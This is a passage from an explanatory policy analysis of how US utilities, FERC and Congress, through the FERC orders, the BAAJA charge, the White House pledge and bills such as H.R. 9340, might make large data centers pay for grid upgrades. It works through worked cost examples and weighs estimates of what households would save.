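Some of the upgrade's cost also goes unrecovered when a data center takes years to reach full use. If the same site reaches 1,000 MW in four equal yearly steps, payment by use recovers $300 million of the $480 million the upgrade costs over those years. An 80% minimum from the first year recovers $408 million. Many contracts, including Ohio's, phase in the minimum instead, so the developer pays less at first and everyone else bears more of the early cost.

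### How a utility can secure the payment

A minimum payment is only a promise, and a company that has abandoned its project may be unable or unwilling to keep it. Utilities therefore combine it with other terms:

- An upfront payment covers the upgrade before construction. If the utility never refunds it, other customers risk only taxes and upkeep, about $20 million a year in this example.
- Collateral is money or a guarantee that the utility can claim if the customer does not pay. It can be a cash deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a promise from a parent company.
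- A minimum monthly payment, as above, charges the customer for a set share of the capacity it requested.
- An exit fee is a sum the customer owes if it leaves before the contract ends.
- The contract length decides how many years the minimum payment and exit fee apply.

Collateral can be too small to cover what the utility has spent. Suppose a developer posts collateral equal to two years of minimum payments, or $192 million, and cancels after the utility has spent $300 million on the upgrade. The utility can claim the $192 million, but other customers must pay the remaining $108 million unless someone else can use the equipment. Collateral that rose with the utility's spending would close this gap.

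Exit fees can fall short in a similar way. A data center that leaves five years into a 12-year contract might owe the remaining seven years of minimum payments, or $672 million, while customers still have $875 million of the original investment to pay off. A fee based on the unpaid investment, minus the value of any capacity that another customer takes over, would match the loss more closely.

Even a data center that honors its whole contract can leave a large bill. After 12 years, $700 million of the investment is still unrecovered, and the upgrade costs about $98 million in the following year. A contract covering the equipment's 40-year life would solve this, but few companies can predict their computing needs that far ahead. The utility is relying on the data center to stay or another customer to want the capacity. That is fairly likely near a growing city but much less likely at a remote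 site with a single large customer.

### The Energy Department's proposal and FERC's orders

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department proposed that FERC adopt national rules for connecting large loads, which it defined as 20 MW or more. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, the department recommended standard study deposits, joint studies of new loads and power plants, and charging each new load for 100% of its network upgrades. Nearly 175 parties sent FERC more than 3,500 pages of comments.

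FERC took the national rule off the agenda just before its June 2026 meeting. On June 18 it instead issued six separate orders, one for each grid operator it regulates. According to Latitude Media, the commissioners voted unanimously and declined to claim federal authority over connecting large loads. They left the national proceeding open for possible action in regions without a grid operator.

The orders rely on Section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC replace a rate after finding it unjust or unreasonable. FERC's findings so far are preliminary. White & Case considers it an open question whether comments on a general rule provide enough evidence against each operator's own rates, so a court challenge is possible.

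Much of the text is about speed and engineering. FERC wants studies to take 60 to 90 days, faster reviews of power plants that serve a large load nearby, and new services for customers that can cut their demand when the grid is strained. To discourage speculative requests, FERC would require customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere and meet readiness requirements that get stricter as the study proceeds.

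FERC calls for searchable public data on the local upgrades that large loads need, and for a standard "cost recovery agreement". The agreement would require a minimum contribution to the transmission owner's revenue requirement if the load is smaller than planned or never appears. FERC would base the minimum on the megawatts requested, though it is open to methods that allow for a gradual start. The agreement would also require enough collateral to secure the payments.

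FERC has not chosen a percentage or an amount of collateral, and has asked the operators and other parties what would be appropriate. The full contribution used to calculate the minimum is also unsettled. FERC says the contribution should be commensurate with the cost of the service, including upgrades, which suggests $120 million in the example. If the operators instead multiply the megawatts requested by the ordinary transmission price, the full contribution would be about $56 million.

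The orders protect other customers from costs if a planned data center is never built, but they do not adopt the department's recommendation that a data center pay for all its network upgrades. They also leave regional cost formulas unchanged and preserve contracts that are signed or nearly complete. Many of the data centers due by 2030 may already have such contracts.

### Why state minimum payments are not enough

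Retail rates in Ohio and other states already require data centers to make minimum payments. These payments protect customers of the utility that serves the data center, but not necessarily customers of neighboring utilities that share the same transmission system.

A cooperative that accounts for a tenth of the other demand on the system would owe about $7 million of the $72 million shortfall when the 1,000 MW data center uses only 400 MW. The main utility may be collecting an extra $48 million from the data center under a state minimum charge, but the cooperative benefits only if the utility subtracts that money from the transmission costs they share. AES Ohio promised to do this in an agreement with Amazon. A group of utilities that depend on other companies' lines told FERC not to rely on such voluntary promises, and FERC agreed in its preliminary findings.

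The Kansas regulator said the state's minimum payments protect retail customers from the cost of serving large loads in Kansas, but not from the cost of regional power lines planned for data centers that are never built. The June orders may not protect customers from that cost either, because they do not change how a region divides the cost of its lines.

The federal agreement also has a gap, because it would normally bind the utility or other supplier that buys transmission service for the data center, not the data center itself. In the example, the supplier would owe $96 million a year. If the state had no minimum payment and the data center paid only $48 million, the supplier's other customers would have to pay the remaining $48 million. Such a shortfall could ruin a small supplier such as the Michigan cooperative with a historical peak of 17 MW.

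Other customers are therefore best protected where the federal and state terms match. FERC would let a supplier count collateral that the data center has already posted under a retail agreement. It also asked whether a direct agreement between the transmission owner and the data center could replace the supplier's agreement if it protected other customers at least as well.

### The grid operators' replies

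The June orders gave the operators 60 days to reply and let them ask for a delay of up to 90 days. According to Howland, Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns, and he called this warning "a statement of duty" and not a threat.

The main filings came on November 16, near the end of the longest possible delay. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five operators submitted extensive changes that differ by region. PJM's single study of large loads and power plants would take a year, much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind. In August, PJM (2026) presented an outline that divided the year into three months of quick feasibility studies, eight months of detailed study and one month to complete the agreements. The outline also included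 a "winnowing mechanism", which could reduce stranded costs by removing weak projects before anyone builds for them.

PJM may have left the minimum contribution to others, since its August outline listed "Transmission Owner cost recovery" among the matters its changes would not affect. FERC addressed its order to the transmission owners as well as PJM, so the owners could propose the agreement themselves. The cost transparency measures in other operators' filings would help a regulator see a shortfall but would not require anyone to pay for it. Parties have 30 days to comment on the replies, so FERC is unlikely to rule before 2027.

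The Energy Department has pressed PJM to keep tracking projects after they are approved. In an October filing about the cost of new power plants, it argued that continuously recording whether a project has opened or been "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" would help assign costs to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). According to Advanced Energy United, a clean energy industry group, an earlier set of principles for PJM would charge data centers for newly auctioned generation "whether the data centers use the power or not". Such a charge requires a record of who asked for the power.

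The same record would also help with transmission. A utility that learned early that a site had shrunk from 1,000 MW to 400 MW might still be able to cancel part of the upgrade or offer the spare capacity to another customer. Tracking costs little compared with an unneeded line, but it works only if developers must report changes promptly.

### What BAAJA adds

BAAJA probably leaves these protections to FERC and the states. Edwards mentions no collateral, minimum payment or exit fee among the duties BAAJA creates. But Heinrich's August bill had provisions on collateral, so the sponsors knew about the problem, and the statute may contain something similar that the summaries omit.

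A general duty to pay could still support a minimum payment. A data center that uses 400 MW and pays $48 million has not covered "all of" the transmission costs of serving it, and FERC could reasonably require the rest. A fixed yearly charge of $120 million would act as a 100% minimum payment for any site that opened. A cancelled project is harder to charge because there is no data center to bill, so the developer would have to sign an agreement and post collateral before construction.

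Heatmap News' *The Senate Permitting Deal Contains a Data Center Double Tap* (2026) says the September version would let states and utilities charge data centers and cryptocurrency miners higher rates to cover the full cost of upgrades. If the final law has that wording, it may cover miners as well, and it would help a utility defend special terms for these customers against a claim of discrimination. However, allowing utilities to charge more would not require them to demand collateral.

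The June orders and BAAJA mostly deal with different parts of the same bill. BAAJA affects the price for each megawatt, and the orders affect how many megawatts the customer must pay for. The earlier system with 10,000 MW of existing demand shows why both matter. If the new site uses only 400 MW, existing customers' yearly costs rise by these amounts:

| | No minimum payment | 80% minimum payment |
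|---|---|---|
| Averaged price | $96 million | $74 million |
| Data center pays the full upgrade price per MW | $72 million | $24 million |

Either change alone removes only about a quarter of the extra cost. Together they remove three-quarters.

But their coverage differs. The June orders apply only in the six grid operators' regions, to new commercial and industrial customers of 50 MW or more that connect above 69 kilovolts. A 30 MW data center in PJM would meet BAAJA's reported threshold but would not owe the minimum contribution. A 60 MW factory there would owe the contribution but not BAAJA's charge. The June orders would not cover a large data center in the Southeast. FERC could use its BAAJA rule to extend the minimum contribution to data centers that the orders do not cover, if the statute allows it.

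### Developers' objections

The data center industry's main public complaint is unequal treatment. Broadband Breakfast reports that when a House committee narrowed the Ratepayer Protection Act to data centers, the Data Center Coalition, the main trade group, argued that the change left the public exposed to costs from other industries. This is a good argument against special terms for data centers, since an empty factory leaves a power line unused just as an empty data center does. It is a weak argument against the June orders, which cover both factories and data centers.

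The industry does not oppose customer protection in principle. Google and Microsoft backed the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to E&E News. Large companies also have some reason to favor collateral requirements, because they can provide collateral more easily than smaller competitors can.

Collateral can be a serious obstacle for a smaller developer. At 1.5% a year, a $192 million letter of credit would cost about $2.9 million annually, which is modest next to a $96 million minimum payment. But a bank may refuse a new company or ask it to deposit the full amount, leaving that money unavailable for construction. A utility can ease this burden by asking for less collateral from companies with strong credit and by releasing it as the data center pays its bills. Waiving collateral for companies with weak credit would put the risk on households, who have less control over whether the project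 succeeds.

Developers can also object to paying for power they do not use. A data center may fill its halls slowly or install more efficient equipment, but with an 80% minimum, a 1,000 MW project saves nothing on transmission by cutting its demand below 800 MW. The counterargument is that the line costs the same either way. A developer unsure of its needs can request 600 MW now and more later, or choose one of the flexible services in the June orders and accept limits on its power use at busy times. Either choice could reduce the upgrades and the minimum payment.

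The objection is stronger when the utility is at fault or loses nothing. A data center should not owe a minimum payment for a line that the utility finishes two years late. The utility also loses nothing if another customer takes, at the same price, the 600 MW that the 400 MW site left unused. It would then collect $72 million from the new customer and $96 million from the original one for an upgrade that costs $120 million. A fair contract would cut the original customer's payment to $48 million.

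## How much money would move, and which costs would stay with households

Goggin and colleagues at Grid Strategies, a power consultancy, produced the main estimate of what BAAJA's charge would raise, with support from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy. They estimate that data centers would pay $55 billion for transmission, $35 billion more than under current policy. Edwards reports that Senator Heinrich's office cites both figures as totals for the next decade.

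Of the $55 billion, only $35 billion could lower other customers' bills. Data centers would pay the other $20 billion even without the law, so quoting $55 billion as the law's effect overstates it by more than half.

### What the estimate depends on

Grid Strategies' announcement gives the totals but not the demand forecast or the price formula behind them. Both matter a great deal. In the earlier pricing example, a 1,000 MW data center paid more than under averaged pricing by these amounts:

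| Upgrades needed | Price formula | Extra payment per year | Data centers needed to raise $3.5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | "And" | $109 million | 32 |
| $1 billion | Higher of the two | $64 million | 55 |
| $200 million | "And" | $22 million | 160 |
| $200 million | Higher of the two | $0 | No number is enough |

Meyer and colleagues, also at Grid Strategies, estimate from utilities' plans that data centers will add about 90,000 MW to peak demand between 2025 and 2030, equal to 90 data centers of this size. In the first row, about a third of that growth would raise $3.5 billion a year, while in the third row, all of it would raise only $2 billion. The $35 billion is therefore plausible if many new data centers need expensive upgrades. If most find sites with spare capacity, it is too high, and there would also be less of a cost shift to correct.

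The demand forecast could easily be wrong, because forecasts have risen quickly and could also fall quickly. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) projects that US electricity use will grow 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, compared with 0.9% a year from 2021 to 2024. The last decade with faster growth was the 1960s. Meyer and colleagues note that utilities and other planners now project six times as much growth in peak demand as they did in 2022.

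Starting the new charge late would lose much less money than permanently exempting data centers that connect before it begins. Suppose data centers arrive at an even pace over ten years and the charge begins three years late. The delay alone reduces the ten-year total by 9%, because few of the data centers are running in the early years. If FERC also permanently exempts those that connected before the charge began, the loss rises to 51%, because they would otherwise have paid for the rest of the decade.

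The baseline could also change, because some states already make data centers pay more than an average price and others may follow. If a state would have charged a data center for its upgrades anyway, counting that payment as an effect of BAAJA would make the estimate too high. The estimate would also be too high if it included data centers that the federal charge cannot apply to, such as those on the main Texas grid.

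Goggin and colleagues published their estimate a week before the bill's first procedural vote, when a large number was useful to the bill's supporters. Their firm also earns part of its income from transmission policy work. Neither fact makes the estimate wrong, but a second estimate from a group with less stake in the result would be useful.

### About $10 a year for each household

The $35 billion comes to $3.5 billion a year. If the United States has 140 million residential electricity customers and they received all of it, each would save $25 a year. Businesses pay for transmission too, so households would probably get less than half. If households got two-fifths, each would save $10 a year, or 83 cents a month, which is about 0.6% of the average bill.

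These are rough calculations, not figures from Grid Strategies, and they assume round numbers for both the customer count and the two-fifths share. Using 145 million customers would only change the $25 to $24. The share matters more. If households received half, as in the Zone A example, they would save $12.50 each. If a state regulator spread the cost as before, they might save nothing.

Utilities requested $31 billion in rate increases in 2025, according to a count by the consumer group PowerLines that Meyer and colleagues cite. Regulators usually approve less than utilities request, but BAAJA's charge would still offset only a small part of one year's increases.

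Savings would also vary widely by place. In Zone A, a single data center that needed costly upgrades made the charge worth $23 a year to each of 600,000 households. A household would save nothing if its utility serves no data centers and pays for no lines built for them. Most of the money would go, as it should, to areas where data centers have strained the grid, so few households would save the national average of $10.

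### Whether data centers have raised other customers' bills

The charge can return only money that other customers would otherwise have paid, so its value depends on how much data centers have been costing them. Studies disagree about the amount, partly because they measure different things.

E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) compares states and finds the smallest rate increases where data centers were growing. California and New York had the largest increases, although their demand fell. A separate E3 paper from June attributes the possible benefit to data centers' steady use of power. A data center with a 1,000 MW peak might average 800 MW over the year, while a group of homes with the same peak might average 400 MW. The data center buys twice as much electricity from equipment of the same size, which spreads the fixed costs over more sales.

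The comparison of states is evidence against the idea that data centers always raise prices, but it is weaker evidence that they lower them. Developers prefer states with cheap power, and high prices discourage consumption, so low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them. Wildfires also contributed heavily to California's price increases, and they are unrelated to how many data centers the state has.

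The average price of electricity can also fall without lowering any existing customer's bill. Suppose a state sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours to households at 17.30 cents each and 5 billion to industry at 8.62 cents, the national average prices for 2025. The overall average is 13 cents. If data centers then buy another 5 billion at the industrial price, the average drops to 11.5 cents, although existing customers pay the same as before. A study needs household prices to rule this out.

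Other studies trace particular costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists did this for the $4.3 billion in PJM connection projects that Energy Central reported. Such studies are much better at showing who paid for a given line, but they leave out what data centers contribute to the rest of the grid, so they can't show whether other customers ended up worse off overall.

Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) describes several ways costs can shift to other customers. Utilities can sign secret contracts with data centers, and if the price is too low, other customers have to make up the difference. Gaps between federal and state regulation can also allow costs to shift.

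A data center can also shift costs to other customers by briefly using less power during the few peak hours that determine many transmission charges. In the earlier example, where the system costs $620 million a year after the upgrades, the data center pays $56 million for its 1,000 MW share of an 11,000 MW peak. If it drops to 500 MW during the hour that sets the charge, it pays about $30 million, and everyone else pays $27 million more. The cut saves no money overall that year because the utility has already built the wires. But if the data center reliably cuts its demand whenever the grid is strained, the utility might avoid the next upgrade. BAAJA could prevent this cost shift for new upgrades if FERC bases the charge on their cost instead of on peak demand.

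The two kinds of study are easier to reconcile when we consider where and when the data centers connected. Rates may fall where the grid has spare capacity, but PJM's data centers arrived quickly in an area that needed new lines. Older data also tends to describe smaller data centers and a grid with more spare capacity, so a finding that rates fell in the past is only weak evidence of how the next 90,000 MW will affect them.

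Even where a new data center lowers the average cost of electricity, the utility may not pass on the benefit. *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* (Burgess 2026) argues that some utilities calculate new rates from updated costs but old, lower sales. For example, a utility with costs of $1.05 billion and sales of 11 billion kilowatt-hours should charge about 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it uses last year's sales of 10 billion, it charges 10.5 cents and collects $105 million more than it needs. Some states later correct such gaps automatically. In other states, a household could pay for growth that should have lowered its rates, and a federal transmission charge would not fix the problem.

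### Higher prices for everyone's electricity

Data centers also affect the cost of generation, the largest part of an electricity bill. Meyer and colleagues study transmission, but they acknowledge that generation policies may involve more money in many regions.

Severin Borenstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in the Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026) that a new data center increases demand for electricity, which can raise the wholesale price for all buyers. Politicians often promise that data centers will pay for their own power, but this does little for anyone else because it does not change the balance of supply and demand that caused the increase.

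Suppose buyers in a region use 100,000 MW on average at $40 per megawatt-hour, and a new 1,000 MW data center raises the price to $41. The data center pays $359 million a year for its power. If none of the other buyers own power plants or have fixed-price contracts, together they pay $876 million a year more for theirs. That money goes to the owners of power plants, and no transmission charge would recover it.

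The $1 increase is an illustration. The real effect on prices varies by hour, and Borenstein expects it to be small in the great majority of hours. Power is expensive in the hours when it is scarce.

He also points out that holding a buyer responsible for this kind of price increase would be unusual. Exporters of liquefied natural gas do not compensate American gas customers when exports raise the domestic price, and nobody has seriously proposed that drivers of electric cars compensate other electricity users. Higher prices also encourage companies to build more power plants. This is a good reason to treat price effects differently from the cost of a substation, but households may still have to pay the higher price for several years while developers build the plants.

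### Payments for generating capacity

The largest measured effect of data centers is on capacity payments. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to be available when demand is high in a future year. All winning plants in an area get the same price per megawatt, so a small shortage can raise the cost of the whole supply. Utilities and other suppliers pay for the capacity and recover the money from their customers.

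NRDC's *A Better Path to Managing Data Center Load Growth* attributes $9.4 billion of additional PJM capacity costs to data centers. Maize quotes an analysis, apparently by PJM's independent market monitor, that puts the effect at $7.3 billion. The two figures probably concern different auctions, so they are not high and low estimates of the same cost.

The analysis that Maize quotes blames the capacity market's high prices "almost entirely" on new data centers. E3, however, names data centers as one of several causes, along with power plant retirements and changes to the market's design.

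Data centers and power plant retirements can each be said to have caused the same entire shortage. Suppose a region has 102,000 MW of power plants and needs 98,000 MW. Then 3,000 MW of plants retire and 3,000 MW of data centers arrive, which leaves 99,000 MW of supply for 101,000 MW of demand. There would have been enough power without either one of these changes. The $7.3 billion and $9.4 billion figures are reasonable estimates of what customers would have paid without the data centers, but that does not mean nothing else contributed.

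The auctions also rely on forecasts. According to the analysis in Maize's article, the price effect comes from both existing and expected data centers. Households can therefore pay for capacity to serve a data center that opens late or never, just as they can with a power line.

| Cost | Amount | Where and when | Would a transmission charge recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra data center payments under BAAJA | $3.5 billion a year | US, average over ten years | Yes |
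| Connection projects passed on to other customers | $4.3 billion to build, or about $520 million in the first year | Seven PJM states, projects from 2024 | For similar new projects |
| Capacity costs attributed to data centers | $7.3 billion | PJM, one auction | No |
| Capacity costs attributed to data centers | $9.4 billion | PJM, one auction | No |

Each capacity figure covers one region for one delivery year, yet each is more than twice what BAAJA's charge would raise nationwide in an average year.

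If a fifth of the country's residential customers, or 28 million, live in PJM's territory and pay two-fifths of the capacity cost, each pays about $104 to $134 for the year, compared with an average saving of $10 from the transmission charge. The capacity cost would be lower for households whose utility owns power plants, because those plants also earn the higher price and the utility may return some of that money to customers. The capacity cost would also fall if enough new plants opened, whereas a transmission upgrade stays in rates for about 40 years.

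If FERC reads "electricity costs" broadly enough to include capacity, BAAJA could have a much larger effect than the $35 billion figure indicates. The narrower reading still looks more likely, and under it BAAJA would not change who pays for capacity.

### Local distribution

Data centers probably add little to distribution costs, since the largest ones hardly use the local network. A 20 MW site is more likely to need work on that network, and state regulators would decide who pays for the work.

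Households would pay most of their distribution costs with or without data centers. These costs limit how much any data center policy can save them, but they are not a major part of the cost shift.

### Whether the Act would raise or lower bills overall

BAAJA does much more than charge data centers. In October, *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) reported that lawmakers were considering new costs and restrictions for data centers while also speeding up the energy infrastructure that data centers need. Critics think the faster infrastructure development will outweigh the costs and restrictions. *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reports that opponents fear the bill will accelerate the data center boom and lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land.

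The critics' case on household bills goes roughly like this:

1. A shortage of grid capacity is holding back data centers.
2. The Act makes it quicker to build lines, pipelines and power plants, so more data centers will open, or open sooner.
3. Their demand will raise the price of power and gas for everyone.
4. The charge covers only transmission, so households will bear the rest.

There is good evidence for the first step. Meyer and colleagues write that large customers have identified inadequate transmission as a key barrier to meeting their schedules, and SEJ's *Congress Looks to Charge Data Centers Billions in Sweeping Energy Plan* (2026) says the bill could help tech companies build data centers more quickly. The third step is doubtful because the same law is supposed to increase supply. The fourth step follows from the narrower reading of the charge.

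Supporters base their case on that supply, and a September fact sheet from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee says the deal will "increase supply, expand the grid, and drive costs down". Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026) explains that bottlenecks keep new power plants from connecting, and that more lines could let them compete, which would lower costs in many cases. A permit for a new transmission line currently takes an average of six and a half years.

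According to King and colleagues, more than 2 million MW of generation and storage was waiting for a grid connection at the end of 2025, and 85% of it was renewable power or storage. The total is over 20 times the expected growth in data center demand by 2030. Much of it will never be built, and a megawatt of solar panels produces far less energy over a year than a data center of the same size uses, but even a modest fraction would help.

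Rhodium Group has the most detailed evidence on the net effect. Kolus and colleagues project that the main provisions would together cut the average household's bill by $41 to $66 in 2035, or 2% to 3%. The provisions on transmission lines alone would save $13 to $48. King and colleagues' earlier analysis projected savings of $50 to $78 in 2040.

The difference between the first two ranges gives a rough upper limit on how much the data center rules save in the model. If the low ends of the ranges correspond to each other, and the high ends do too, the remaining provisions save $18 to $28 a year. That figure also includes savings from cheaper gas pipelines and more certainty for wind permits, so the data center rules account for only part of it. This is broadly consistent with the Grid Strategies estimate of $10 a year.

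In its New York case study, Rhodium assumes that the rules shift the cost of both new generating capacity and transmission to data centers. If the final law covers only transmission, households would save less than the model predicts.

Some of the other savings depend on specific projects. Kolus and colleagues expect certainty about permits to let 1.7 gigawatts of offshore wind open in New York in 2027 and about 1 gigawatt of wind open in Colorado within a year. These forecasts are more convincing than a general promise of more supply because developers have already planned the projects.

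Some results from the same modeling support the critics. In one of the three scenarios, new pipelines allow more liquefied natural gas exports, which temporarily raises gas prices in the 2030s and makes electricity more expensive in some states than it would be without the Act. With the transmission provisions alone, household bills do not fall in 2 to 11 of the 48 states modeled.

King and colleagues project that the Act would reduce US greenhouse gas emissions in every scenario, by 5 million to 148 million metric tons in 2040, and add 17 to 249 gigawatts of clean power by then. Both results contradict the claim that the Act would mainly help fossil fuels, at least within the United States. But the low end of each range is close to no effect, and the model covers only parts of the bill as introduced in September. Objections to weaker environmental review also do not depend on total national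 emissions.

The effect on household bills depends largely on how many extra data centers BAAJA brings. Kolus and colleagues attribute 61% to 70% of the growth in electricity demand through 2035 to data centers. If they assume the same data center demand with and without BAAJA, their results cannot test the critics' main claim that the bill will increase that demand.

Savings of $41 to $66 per household would total $5.7 billion to $9.2 billion across 140 million households in 2035. If the Act brought in enough extra data centers to cause another capacity price increase like the one in PJM, households would lose about $2.9 billion to $3.8 billion of that, or between a third and two-thirds, based on the earlier capacity figures. Households would still save money on average, but those in the affected region would not, because each would pay over $100 more for capacity and save at most $66.

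Such an increase is more likely in the next few years than in 2035. King and colleagues put the average time to build a high-voltage interstate line at ten years, and data centers can open much sooner. Some households could therefore face higher prices before they benefit from new lines. Kolus and colleagues estimate that the average household would save only $196 to $334 in total through 2035, which suggests that the savings build slowly.

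The evidence favors the supporters on whether bills would rise or fall in the long run, because they have a model of the whole power system, while the critics mostly have an argument about what it leaves out. That argument is reasonable, however, and running the model with more data centers under BAAJA than without it would do much to settle the question.

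## Other ways to make data centers pay

BAAJA's charge probably leaves out generation, which makes up more of a household's bill than transmission does. Washington politicians proposed four other designs in 2026, three of which cover generation. The designs also differ in whom they bind, who enforces them, and what happens if a state or a company does nothing.

### The White House pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI were the first to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). By August, 200 utilities, data center companies and Republican governors had signed, Latitude Media reports.

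The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five promises. Two have little to do with ordinary bills: companies will hire and train local workers, and will lend their backup generators to the grid during shortages "whenever possible". The other three concern costs:

- **New supply.** Companies will "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need and pay its full cost.
- **Delivery.** They will pay for all the new power delivery equipment that their data centers require, including "adequate network upgrade costs".
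- **Unused power.** They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and will pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether they use it or not.

On paper, the pledge covers much more than BAAJA. The first promise addresses part of Borenstein's objection that a data center can pay for its own power and still raise the price for everyone else. If the company also adds a new plant that produces as much power as the data center uses, the wholesale price should stay about the same. But the plant would have to open no later than the data center, and the pledge sets no dates.

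The pledge also names no penalty and no agency to check compliance. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not increase household electricity costs, but a household whose bill goes up has no practical way to enforce that guarantee. It would first have to show that data centers caused the increase, which even specialists dispute. A lawsuit would probably fail anyway, because the household has no contract with the company and the wording is too vague for a court to calculate damages. Nobody has defined "adequate", and a promise to negotiate a rate does not set the rate.

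A company also cannot keep the promise by itself, because the utility has to propose a separate rate and the state regulator has to approve it. If either doesn't, the company pays the ordinary rate and other customers cover any shortfall.

Latitude Media writes that the pledge "has no real teeth" and that most of the energy industry reacted to it with indifference, but also reports that it complicated at least one major transmission line whose cost was due to go into general rates. A regulator can also quote the pledge to a signatory that resists paying. The promises become enforceable once a utility contract or state tariff includes them. Latitude Media counts 18 states with a tariff designed for data centers.

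### The Ratepayer Protection Act and the duty to consider

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, by 417 votes to 3 on September 16, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. Representative Evans, one of its two lead sponsors, told colleagues in July that it "codifies" the president's pledge and "does not impose a federal mandate", Broadband Breakfast reports. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill turns the pledge's promises about costs into a precise standard but lets each state decide whether to use it.

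The standard in the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), the committee version of the bill, requires a utility to charge a large data center, through its rates, "the full, incremental cost of any generation, transmission, or distribution upgrade" needed to serve it. The data center still owes the money if it ends its contract or stops buying power. Before starting an upgrade, the utility must obtain a payment or a financial guarantee to cover the cost. Data centers that already have contracts keep their current terms.

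Including generation can greatly increase the cost assigned to a data center. Suppose the Zone A utility spends $600 million on transmission for the 1,000 MW data center and another $2 billion on a power plant. At the 12% yearly rate used throughout, the transmission costs $72 million a year and the plant costs $240 million, excluding fuel. The standard would assign all $312 million to the data center, while a charge for transmission alone would leave the state regulator to decide who pays the $240 million.

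The standard would have less effect in much of PJM, where many utilities own no power plants and buy capacity through the regional auction. A higher auction price is not an upgrade cost, so the customers who now pay the capacity costs described earlier would probably keep paying most of them.

H.R. 9340 relies on the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, the law that the Supreme Court upheld in *FERC v. Mississippi*. The 1978 law contains a list of standards that states must consider, and Congress has added to the list several times. For a new standard on data centers, the procedure would be:

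1. Within a year, the state regulator opens a case or sets a hearing date for each utility whose rates it controls. Municipal utilities and cooperatives that set their own rates do the same for themselves.
2. The regulator gives public notice and holds a hearing. Customers have a right to take part.
3. Within two years, it decides in writing, on the evidence from the hearing, whether the standard is appropriate.
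4. It adopts the standard or declines to. If it finds the standard appropriate and still declines, it must publish its reasons.

A state that misses the deadline must consider the standard in the first rate case that begins more than three years after enactment. A customer can sue in state court to make the regulator hold the hearing, but not to make it adopt the standard. In the meantime, the old rates stay in force.

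The committee version exempts a state from the hearing if it already has a comparable standard, has held a proceeding on one, or has a legislature that "has voted on" one. The vote need not have been in favor, so a state whose legislature rejected such a standard before the bill became law would have no further duty.

The 1978 law also covers only utilities that sell more than 500 million kilowatt-hours a year to retail customers. The Michigan cooperative with a historical peak of 17 MW would sell only about 150 million even if its customers drew peak power every hour of the year. The law would not cover it until well after its first large data center opened, and by then it would already have made the costly decisions.

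A compulsory hearing still puts the utility's cost figures on the record and gives household advocates a case to argue, which could matter most in states that have no rules for large loads. It also raises few legal problems, because states keep all their authority over retail rates.

### Why Heinrich blocked it

In July, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), the Senate companion to the House bill. On September 17, the day after the House vote, Republicans tried to pass the House bill in the Senate. Heinrich blocked it, saying it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. KFYI's *Democrat Blocks Bill On Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026) reports that his main complaint was a lack of enforcement. Heinrich offered a stricter alternative, apparently his own GRID Savings Act,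 but it also met opposition.

One senator's objection can stop a bill this way only when its supporters ask for unanimous consent. They could have tried again through the slower ordinary procedure, but some other Democrats also had doubts. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who has his own more prescriptive bill, called the measure "a step in the right direction" that "leaves significant gaps", according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*.

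Heinrich was right about enforcement, but his alternative left out generation and distribution, so the House bill covered a wider range of costs. The better argument for blocking the House bill is the political one that a law passed almost unanimously might have let Congress treat the problem as solved. Thirteen days later, Heinrich and three colleagues introduced BAAJA, which included a compulsory charge.

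That argument is much weaker now that BAAJA is law. The two measures would work together reasonably well, with FERC handling transmission and states considering a standard for generation and distribution. Regulators would need to make sure a data center did not pay the same $72 million for transmission under both. The Senate could still pass H.R. 9340 before this Congress ends in early January, though it has little time.

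### Heinrich's GRID Savings Act

Heinrich introduced the GRID Savings Act on August 3. He argued that the biggest new electricity users should follow the same basic rules as new power plants, which have had to pay for their connections for two decades (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay*, 2026). He presented the bill as a way to give the White House pledge "teeth". On a podcast, he said, "Pledges are great, but show me the reality" (quoted in Siegel, *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*, 2026).

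The bill would give FERC jurisdiction over how loads of 150 MW or more connect to the interstate transmission system. FERC would have one year to issue a final rule, which is a tight schedule because Order No. 2023 took 13 months just to go from proposal to final rule. The rule would apply to every "transmitting utility", a term that includes municipal utilities and cooperatives that own transmission lines. FERC has little authority over the rates most of these municipal utilities and cooperatives charge.

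As described earlier, a large customer would pay in full for its dedicated line, but the utility would credit back the customer's payment for network upgrades. If the line cost $50 million and the upgrades $1 billion, the customer would end up paying less than 5% of the total after the credits, not counting the ordinary charges every customer pays.

The U.S. Senate draft also gives the customer choices that could reduce the total cost. The utility's study would have to present reasonable alternatives, such as a connection with limits on power use or equipment that lets existing lines carry more power, and estimate the cost and schedule of each. The customer could choose among them, and could build some of the upgrades itself if it thought it could do so faster or more cheaply.

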